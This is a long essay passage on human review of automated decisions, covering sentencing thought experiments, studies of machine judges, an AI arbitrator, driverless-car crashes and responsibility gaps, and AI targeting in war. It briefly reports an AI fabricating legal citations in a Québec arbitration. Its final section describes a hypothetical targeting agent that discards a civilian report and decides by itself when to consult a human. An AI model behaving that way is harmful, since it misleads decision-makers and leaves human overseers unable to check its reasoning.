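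Gaube and colleagues treat the reviewer's task as detecting a signal. She can detect an error only if its signs are available to her, she notices them, and she knows what they mean. For example, a radiologist checking software that looks for bleeding in the brain needs the scan as well as the software's score, a screen that doesn't obscure a faint grey patch, and enough experience to recognise it. She also needs permission to change the report. Gaube and colleagues would add people who look across many cases, such as a senior colleague who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. A radiologist who sees one patient at a time could easily miss that decline.

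Even a well-equipped reviewer will become less accurate if she never learns when she was wrong. Airports address this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately telling the screener whether she caught them. An insurer could add invented claims with known answers to a doctor's queue in the same way. This would also let the insurer measure *c* and *f*, which it can rarely determine from ordinary records.

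Counting overrides doesn't show whether reviewers correct the machine's errors. The EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers accepted its rating 95 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the officers changed the right ratings. Suppose two reviewers each override 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the machine is wrong in 50. If the first overrides exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. If the second picks at random, she corrects two or three errors and creates 47 or 48, leaving about 95.

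An insurer that knows how good its reviewers' overrides are can change the rules for overriding. For example, it could require two reviewers to reach the same conclusion independently before overturning a decision. If each reviewer catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 3 percent of correct decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would correct 8 of the machine's 50 errors and wrongly overturn about one correct decision. That would leave about 43 errors, compared with 58 for one reviewer and 50 for the machine alone. Real reviewers have similar training and would often make mistakes on the same cases, so the benefit could well be smaller. The rule would also leave more wrongful refusals in place than a single reviewer would. An insurer that cares most about those might let either reviewer approve a claim alone.

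## Whether anything is lost when a machine decides correctly

An insurer employs reviewers to catch its software's mistakes. If the software stopped making mistakes, the insurer would have no reason to keep the reviewers, unless a decision by a person is worth something in itself. Studies of error rates can't settle whether it is, so it helps to imagine a case without errors.

### Frank and George

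Frank and George each burgled an empty house last spring. They stole about the same amount and have similar criminal records. Each has a hearing, where his lawyer asks for a short sentence. A judge sentences Frank to three years in prison and a machine gives George the same sentence, which is correct in both cases. The two men get the same two pages of reasons, word for word, and the same right to appeal.

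Solove and Matsumi would say that no sentence length is correct. For this comparison, it's enough that any fair and well-informed judge would accept three years. The machine also has to be as reliable as the judge. Otherwise George could complain that the court exposed him to a greater risk of a wrong sentence, even though he happened to get the right one.

People had a part in George's sentence, but only before his case came up. Huq points out that people choose a machine's goal, select and label its training data, and keep correcting it. He concludes that a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has assessed someone. He looks for a reason why that moment should matter, and finds none that would support a general right.

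### Accuracy and taking part

Even a wrong sentence might not give George a right to a human judge. American courts mostly judge accuracy across the whole system, and they convict on proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard under which some innocent people will go to prison. On this view, George can demand a system with few enough errors, and an accurate enough machine would meet that demand. People who defend human decisions can agree, since they usually assume for the sake of argument that the machine is accurate.

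Defendants in the United States may represent themselves even if they would do better with a lawyer, which suggests that the law values participation for its own sake. Huq thinks the law instead protects a defendant's choice of who acts for them, because the same part of the Constitution lets defendants choose a lawyer, and most then leave the talking to that lawyer.

This shows that George doesn't have to speak for himself, but he may still need someone to listen, since a lawyer who asks for leniency is still asking someone. Huq also admits that he may not have a complete answer to the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on letting them take part as responsible equals. Huq doesn't find this convincing, but a full reply would require a theory of what makes a state legitimate, which he doesn't offer.

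He then argues that having a machine decide may be more dignified. Frank had to stand in front of a powerful stranger who went through his failings in public and might have taken a dislike to him. George at least didn't have to face the stranger. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that software might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma of asking for help.

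The point is stronger in a benefits office than in a courtroom. Carol Dunn has done nothing wrong, and she might well prefer not to describe her back pain and debts to a stranger. A criminal trial exists to judge someone, so it is less obvious that George gains by escaping a person's judgement.

### Giving and getting reasons

People may want a human decision so that they can explain what the machine missed. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

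Huq thinks Catherine Taylor's story is a poor guide to policy. If everyone the machine refuses can appeal to a person, people with bad claims, whom he calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal too. The official will believe some of them and disbelieve some people with valid claims like Catherine's. Huq compares this with what happened after 2005, when the Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. He would rather fix the data that harmed Taylor, which would also help everyone else with the same problem.

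That is a serious argument about how to reduce mistakes, but someone could accept all of it and still think George has lost something, because his case involved no mistake.

A person may also want reasons for a decision. Huq replies that governments often act without giving any. The Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation, and a trial judge can reject a lawyer's objection with one word. He adds that the reasons for a machine's decision come from its designers, who supplied them earlier when they chose its goal and its data.

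Juries are an even better example. Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, points out in her *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that juries give no reasons and that nobody can check whether they followed the judge's instructions. The public accepts them anyway. Stern therefore suggests that the trouble with machines may be the absence of any human and moral framework, not the lack of an explanation. If she is right, a better explanation from the machine wouldn't satisfy George.

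George did get two pages of reasons, but it matters whether the machine used them to reach its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would object if it had arrived at three years through patterns of syntax and then produced a legal justification to match. George could fairly complain that the document misled him about why he was going to prison. Frank would have the same complaint if his judge had chosen a sentence on other grounds and then written legal reasons to justify it.

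If the reasons actually produced the sentence, that complaint no longer applies. Tasioulas could still say that nobody is answerable to George for his sentence in the way Frank's judge is answerable to Frank.

### Judging someone as an individual

A common objection to machine decisions is that they treat people as members of groups. Huq answers that officials generalise too, and that a machine can take account of facts about an individual. He sees nothing wrong with statistical prediction, since governments already rely on it when they require seat belts or vaccines.

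He does see a problem when a court has to establish what someone did. His example, which builds on work by the philosopher Martin Smith, is a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but if the screen had been red, only the friend would have known.

A court that convicted George because nine in ten men like him were burglars would be in the owner's position. It would have convicted him even if he had stayed at home, so the threat of conviction would give him no reason to obey the law. Huq says deterrence is the state's concern, not George's. But this seems to overlook an innocent man's obvious interest in being judged on evidence that depends on whether he committed the crime.

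Still, this is a demand about evidence. A machine could meet it by examining George's fingerprints, and a judge who relied on a stereotype would fail to meet it, so the demand gives George no reason to insist that a person decide.

Huq concedes in passing that machines may be unsuitable for decisions whose main purpose is to assign blame. George's sentence expresses blame as well as keeping him locked up, while refusing Dunn a benefit isn't supposed to blame her. A human decision therefore plausibly matters more in George's case than in hers, although Susienka would include some refusals of care among the decisions that people owe to one another.

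### Effects on everyone else

A society might want human judges for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that a court produces only rulings and justifications. For example, a judge who sentences burglars every week also has regular occasions to question the law, and these would disappear if a machine took over, even if it passed exactly the same sentences.

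Huq accepts that such effects can matter. Having a person decide could slow the use of lethal drones, let the law change over time, or stop lawmakers from controlling every case. But he thinks these are reasons to design institutions in a certain way and don't give each defendant a right to a human decision. He also thinks a legislature or an auditor might achieve the same effects.

He seems to be right about that. A court could keep its judges in touch with the law by having them decide a random fifth of burglary cases. If keeping them in touch were the only reason for having human judges, George couldn't complain that his case was among the four-fifths decided by machine.

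Huq himself excludes decisions with an ethical element, and what George deserves is an ethical question. But Huq presents this as a limit on what machines can do, and the example assumes that engineers have overcome that limit. If the limit was the only objection, it no longer applies in this example.

### The bored judge

Susienka thinks something would be missing even if human experts agreed with the machine, because nobody bore the moral weight of the decision. We can test how much a human judge adds with a third burglar, Henry. His judge has forty cases that day. She thinks about lunch while his lawyer speaks, skims two pages a clerk wrote, and gives him the correct sentence of three years.

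Henry got a human decision, but he didn't get the attention that Susienka describes. If attention is what matters, a right to a human decision guarantees very little, and George has lost something only by comparison with a defendant whose judge did her job well.

Critics of the dignity argument about killing make a similar comparison. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubts that a weapon's autonomy makes a difference to its victims' dignity. Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons on other grounds, also notes that deaths at human hands can be just as degrading. A pilot who drops a bomb from a great height may never think about the people below. Soldiers who kill at close range have sometimes felt contempt for their victims, which machines do not feel.

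Someone who agrees with Heyns can reply that the pilot was at least capable of understanding what he was doing, and should have thought about it. Likewise, Henry's judge owed him her attention, and he can blame her for withholding it. Nobody let George down in the same way. The state neglected him as a matter of policy, by arranging for no one to be there to pay attention.

This difference is real but smaller than the one between Frank and George. Henry has someone to blame afterwards, but he got no more of anyone's attention at the time. If a court's judges are usually like Henry's, the argument supports giving them fewer cases at least as much as it supports keeping the machine out.

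### Sympathy and precedent

Frank's judge could have shown him mercy. Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because it is discretionary. But a person with no right to something can still have a right to ask for it. A prisoner isn't entitled to a pardon, yet he would have a fair complaint if the government abolished the office that reads pardon petitions. George might make the same complaint about a machine that couldn't show mercy, even though a judge who could show mercy would have turned him down.

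Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how a language model responds to a sympathetic defendant. They repeated an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an invented appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent.

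The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was strongly affected by precedent and unaffected by sympathy, while the judges were the opposite. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to try to make the model behave more like the judges, but this didn't work. They concluded that it was a "formalist" judge, one that sticks to the legal rules.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models might behave differently. The experiment is still interesting because law students also took part and responded much as the model did, so the contrast isn't simply between people and machines. Something about being a judge, perhaps years of seeing what sentences do to people, seems to make sympathy count for more.

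A Washington Post article in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom, and that these might be the same thing. Mercy is easiest to defend when it responds to something like remorse or a sick child at home. If judges are only responding to a flattering description, a likeable burglar with a good lawyer will do better than an awkward burglar, so George may prefer the machine if he is awkward.

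The result also makes the example of Frank and George look less realistic. If judges and machines respond to different things, they will often give different sentences, and people will disagree about which is correct. Someone who thinks sympathy should count will consider the machine's sentence mistaken, while a formalist will consider the judge's mistaken.

### What people think of machine judges

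Most people seem to dislike the idea of being in George's position. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making them even when the outcome was good. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It was weaker in some studies where the machine only gave advice or seemed more expert, but it was hard to eliminate.

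Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate the fairness of decisions about bail, sentencing and consumer disputes. The cases varied in whether the judge was a human or a machine, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. Participants thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so participants saw some value in a hearing before a machine.

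A hearing and an understandable decision could make up for some or even all of the gap, so a machine that offered a hearing could seem as fair as a human judge who didn't. Frank had a hearing too, so the result doesn't show that people would see his treatment and George's as equally fair.

Chen and colleagues also found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference for human judges than beliefs about whether the judge understood the defendant or let him have his say. This is awkward for Susienka and Tasioulas, since it suggests that people want a human judge largely because they expect better decisions. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and people who already dislike machine judges might call them inaccurate because of that dislike.

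A newer paper suggests that the public's preferences differ even more from the philosophers'. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, some of whom read about a person who considered an algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision. Adding this person closed the fairness gap, even when he barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated machine judges as less fair, but saw little difference between human judges and a human working with AI.

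If people cared mainly about someone bearing the moral weight, a judge who hardly looked at the file should have seemed little better than a machine. Chen, Hermstrüwer and their co-authors warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a flawed system look legitimate. The danger is a practical one, because surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

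Courts have reasons to care about these attitudes whether or not they are justified. A defendant who feels humiliated is worse off for it. There is also evidence that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence.

But the attitudes can't show that the court wronged George. People can resent something harmless, and they can also get used to a real wrong. Huq suspects that what strikes us as dehumanising will seem mundane to our children. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who didn't. Using it may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. Even if use did increase trust, they could have either lost a mistaken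 belief that something was missing or stopped noticing a real loss.

Researchers could learn more by describing Frank, George and Henry to the same people and telling them that all three sentences were correct and that the judges and the machine were equally reliable. If people thought Frank had been treated better than Henry, they would be valuing the judge's attention. If they also thought Henry had been treated better than George, they would be valuing a human judge even when she was inattentive. Philosophers would then know which of these preferences people held, but would still have to argue about whether they were reasonable.

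### When both sides agree

George might have less to complain about if he had chosen the machine. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings to settle disputes out of court, has an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims and lets them check the summary, then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues it. In early tests, cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less.

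The name is misleading, because this is decision support. But the two companies never see the draft. If the arbitrator issued it unchanged after a quick look, they couldn't tell from the decision itself.

Consent matters a lot if the right to a human decision belongs to the person affected, since people can usually give up their own rights. It does less to address worries about how the law develops, because two builders can't consent for everyone else.

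The choice also has to be fair. A construction company with a lawyer can refuse the AI arbitrator and get an ordinary arbitration. But if George is in jail awaiting his sentence, and the court offers him a machine tomorrow or a judge in three months, he would be agreeing to the machine mostly to avoid the wait in jail. The same goes for Dunn if she has to choose between a decision by software today and one by an official after her rent is due.

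People who choose a human arbitrator haven't agreed to let a machine decide. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a Canadian dispute over about 1.2 million dollars, in which the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it came too late. AI had made up the legal authorities central to his reasoning. The Québec Superior Court set the decision aside and said that people who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to decide the case personally.

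The court said that AI assistance, or even some false citations, doesn't necessarily invalidate a decision, and that a procedural fault must be significant to do so. It therefore left open what should happen if an arbitrator signs a flawless AI draft without reading it. The rule against delegating decisions suggests that a court should set the decision aside, but if the draft was correct, the losing side would struggle to show that the fault had done any harm.

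## Who is responsible when an automated car kills

A court can set aside an arbitrator's decision, but after a fatal crash it can only decide who is responsible. Driving is a good test of the claims that automation saves lives and that it leaves nobody responsible when someone does die. If both are true, a society has to decide how much safety it would give up to keep someone responsible.

### The safety record

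Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. Its taxis had about 3 of these serious crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

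| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are rear-end crashes, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from an insurer-funded research institute, found that another car had hit the Waymo in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

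Waymo's cars are hard to compare with human drivers because people don't report many of their crashes to the police, while Waymo has had to report even scrapes. Waymo therefore focuses on serious crashes and raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent.

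Teoh and colleagues instead read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or possibly for only 22 percent. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers over 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, and 81 percent fewer crashes with an injury. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so Waymo's good record can't be extended to driverless cars in general.

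The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds unreported crashes. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, 90 percent below the first benchmark and 47 percent below the second. The second comparison puts the company at a disadvantage because Waymo's count includes injuries that the police may never have heard about.

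It is harder to show that automated cars save lives. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were in about 1.1 fatal crashes for every 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of being in none. Even over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in only about six fatal crashes, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. A fall in deaths is likely, since serious injuries have fallen so much, but nobody has yet measured it.

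The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That can't explain the whole difference, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82 percent too. The comparison leaves out freeways and provides little evidence about snow. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also cautions in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of those miles were driven with versions no longer in use.

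### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumes that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. If an ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for how they used it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible for the fault. This doesn't work for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour comes partly from experiences that the manufacturer never saw and the operator can't interpret. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

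In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He considers three candidates for blame when such a weapon commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and they can't control its later choices any more than parents can control those of a child who has left home. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't choose the target. The machine chose the target, but it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

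It makes even less sense to blame a passenger asleep in the back of a Waymo than to blame Sparrow's commander. The passenger chose where to go, but had about as much control over the driving as someone on a bus.

### Filling the gap, or denying it

Responsibility depends largely on what a person has to foresee. Anybody who puts thousands of automated cars on the road knows that some of them will hit someone, even though no engineer could predict a particular crash. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin use this in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) to argue that users could share responsibility as a group, because they all take the same small risk with other people's lives and only bad luck determines whose car kills. They suggest that users pay for the harm together, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

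Someone could also accept responsibility beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. A car company's chief executive might do the same for its cars. Her promise would give her a strong motive to be careful, but it wouldn't make her guilty if she was careful and a car killed someone anyway. Volunteering also wouldn't be enough to satisfy tracing, one of the conditions for meaningful human control, because tracing requires her to understand what the system can do.

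In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) places responsibility with the company. He thinks an automated car acts under the supervision of people who set its goals, watch how it performs and can change it. This is a good answer to Sparrow's comparison with parents, at least for cars. Waymo collects data from its fleet and rewrites the software, so it keeps more control over its cars than parents have over a grown child. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. A company must take responsibility for each authorised self-driving system, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

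Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology because if one doesn't fit a case, another may.

These replies deal with most of the problem but leave one awkward case. Suppose a company tests its cars thoroughly, watches them closely and fixes every fault it finds, and a car still kills a child because of one that nobody could have discovered. The company can pay, apologise and change the software, but it did nothing wrong. John Danaher (2016) calls this a "retribution gap", because people will want to punish somebody but no one will deserve it.

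If nobody is to blame when a driverless car kills someone, how bad that is depends on how safe the cars are. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and a careless driver is to blame for 60 of those deaths. If driverless cars would kill 20 people, with nobody to blame for any of them, the number of deaths with nobody to blame would fall from 40 to 20. Someone who objects to such deaths should prefer the driverless cars. If the cars would kill 50 people, the city would have half as many deaths but ten more with nobody to blame. Only in that case would it have to choose between safety and having someone to blame.

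### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and according to Smart Cities Dive, it kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to stop the car from reacting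 to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, Streetsblog USA reports, because it wasn't compatible with the self-driving system.

Vasquez was looking down. Fortune (2019) reported she was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers said a television show was playing but that she was looking at the app Uber used to message its staff, according to Fox News.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber's test unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number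 of people in each car from two to one.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, though it is often the first one people give. The software hadn't learned a behaviour that no one could have predicted. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Several people could have foreseen the danger and done something about it, but only one of them went before a criminal court.

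### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which Karen Yeung uses in her warning about human checkers, describes what happened to Vasquez. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish points out that a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

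Vasquez fits the description only in part. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, so Vasquez had real control and didn't use it. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had to sit through hours without needing to intervene and still be ready to act within seconds, with no colleague to notice if her attention drifted.

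One way to divide the blame is to ask whether another safety driver would have been watching the road. If nearly any other driver would have been, most of the blame belongs to Vasquez. If many would have stopped paying attention by then, Uber should have expected a crash like this sooner or later, and the choice of driver mattered less than the design of the job. Uber could have found out beforehand how often its drivers looked away by checking recordings from the cameras inside its cars.

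### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami was able to consider the responsibility of both a driver and a company in the same case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay alert, so it is driver assistance, unlike Waymo's driverless system. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly hurt.

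The trial judge set out the agreed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not sound an alarm or engage its emergency brakes. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45-mile-an-hour limit that Autopilot sets on such roads, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing it had also turned off the emergency braking. He accepted that watching the road was his job, but said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

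Tesla had reason to know about drivers like McGee. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed driving with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't seriously restrict his use of the feature. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road.

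In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, according to Expert Institute, so Tesla's share came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. McGee had settled separately.

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers aren't responsible for the harm reckless drivers cause. The judge refused in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, so the appeals court may still reduce or overturn the award.

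Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that it makes no sense to punish Tesla so heavily when the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. But a share of responsibility for a crash doesn't measure how badly someone behaved. McGee made a terrible mistake over a few seconds, while Tesla had months to decide what to do about drivers who kept ignoring its warnings. Whether Tesla's decisions were bad enough to justify punitive damages under Florida law is a separate and difficult question.

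The verdict is at least evidence against the idea that automation makes responsibility impossible to assign. The jury could hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible, and it didn't let the company shift all the blame onto the driver. However, an earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

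### Paying, blaming and explaining

After the Tempe crash, different organizations handled compensation, blame and explanation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, the criminal court dealt with Vasquez, and the NTSB explained the crash. American law bars anyone from using NTSB reports in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for the agency to investigate causes without assigning blame.

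The three can be separated, but they affect one another. Tesla had settled many similar cases or got them dismissed, and a family can be paid in a settlement without the public learning anything. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data didn't exist. An independent researcher recovered it, and the judge later sanctioned the company for what she called "willful" violations, according to Electrek. Without a lawsuit over who was to blame, perhaps nobody would have looked for the data.

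If human agency is people's ability to understand and change the decisions that govern their lives, it depends most on an explanation of the crash. Angulo needs money to live with his injuries, but an insurer could pay him without knowing why the car didn't brake. An explanation lets him and everyone else who stands beside a road argue about what should change, but it is of little use unless someone has the power and the duty to make the change.

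Blame depends on whether anyone did wrong. If someone did, as in Tempe and perhaps in Key Largo, leaving out blame fails to treat the victim as someone others had a duty not to endanger. Blaming someone when nobody did wrong doesn't give the family any more control over what happens next.

Public authorities can restrict automated cars without finding anyone to blame, even when no one has been hurt. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. No one was hurt. Sataua reports that six days after the first incident, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it until the company can show that its cars handle such situations safely. The department had also restricted Waymo's freeway driving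 in May after similar incidents, but the cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo made corrections.

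## Whether people can keep control of killing in war

A regulator can keep driverless cars off the freeway until their maker shows that they can handle it. An army can seldom wait for such proof, because it may need its software during combat. If it then bombs the wrong house, the people inside have no way to contest the decision. War is therefore the hardest test of whether people can hand decisions to machines and still keep control.

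### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

A drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it is an autonomous weapon. Decision-support software only proposes targets, and an officer decides whether to attack.

Diplomats in Geneva have argued about autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) gives a working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

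The group refined its definition in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. A weapon counts as autonomous if officers send it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, but apparently not if they send it against one column of tanks that they have picked out themselves.

Software that only proposes targets falls outside the definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. A treaty based on that definition would leave armies free to use such software, even if the person does almost nothing.

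### One strike from start to finish

Suppose Major Lind has to stop ammunition from reaching the front, and her brigade uses an AI agent built around a language model to sort incoming intelligence and look for targets. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents like this can remove human judgement from the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) even if a person approves every strike.

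The agent receives conflicting data from a drone, a radar, a patrol and intercepted messages. The radar measures one truck at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures one at 38, so the agent has to work out whether they are the same truck. The drone shows four trucks, the patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted message contains a request for fuel for six. An aid worker has also reported that families are leaving a nearby village by truck, but the agent rates this report as unreliable and leaves it out.

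Next, the agent has to identify the trucks. It has a record of a similar convoy that carried ammunition, so it raises its estimate of the probability that this one does too. It could send another drone to look, but the agent itself decides when it has enough evidence and whether to ask a person.

It then nominates the trucks as a target, with 91 percent confidence, and recommends a missile. Lind never asked about these trucks. That morning she told the agent to keep ammunition away from the front, and it broke her order into smaller goals, including watching this road.

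Lind has two minutes to decide whether to approve the strike. She looks at a photo, a map and the score, checks that no houses are nearby, considers whether a missile would be excessive, and approves. The attack takes another four minutes. If a bus pulls up beside the trucks in that time, she can save its passengers only if someone is still watching and the missile can still turn away.

The missile wouldn't have flown without Lind's approval, so she was in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test. She took her job seriously, but she never heard about the families. If an investigator asked why the missile hit those trucks, most of the explanation would be what the agent did before she looked at the screen.

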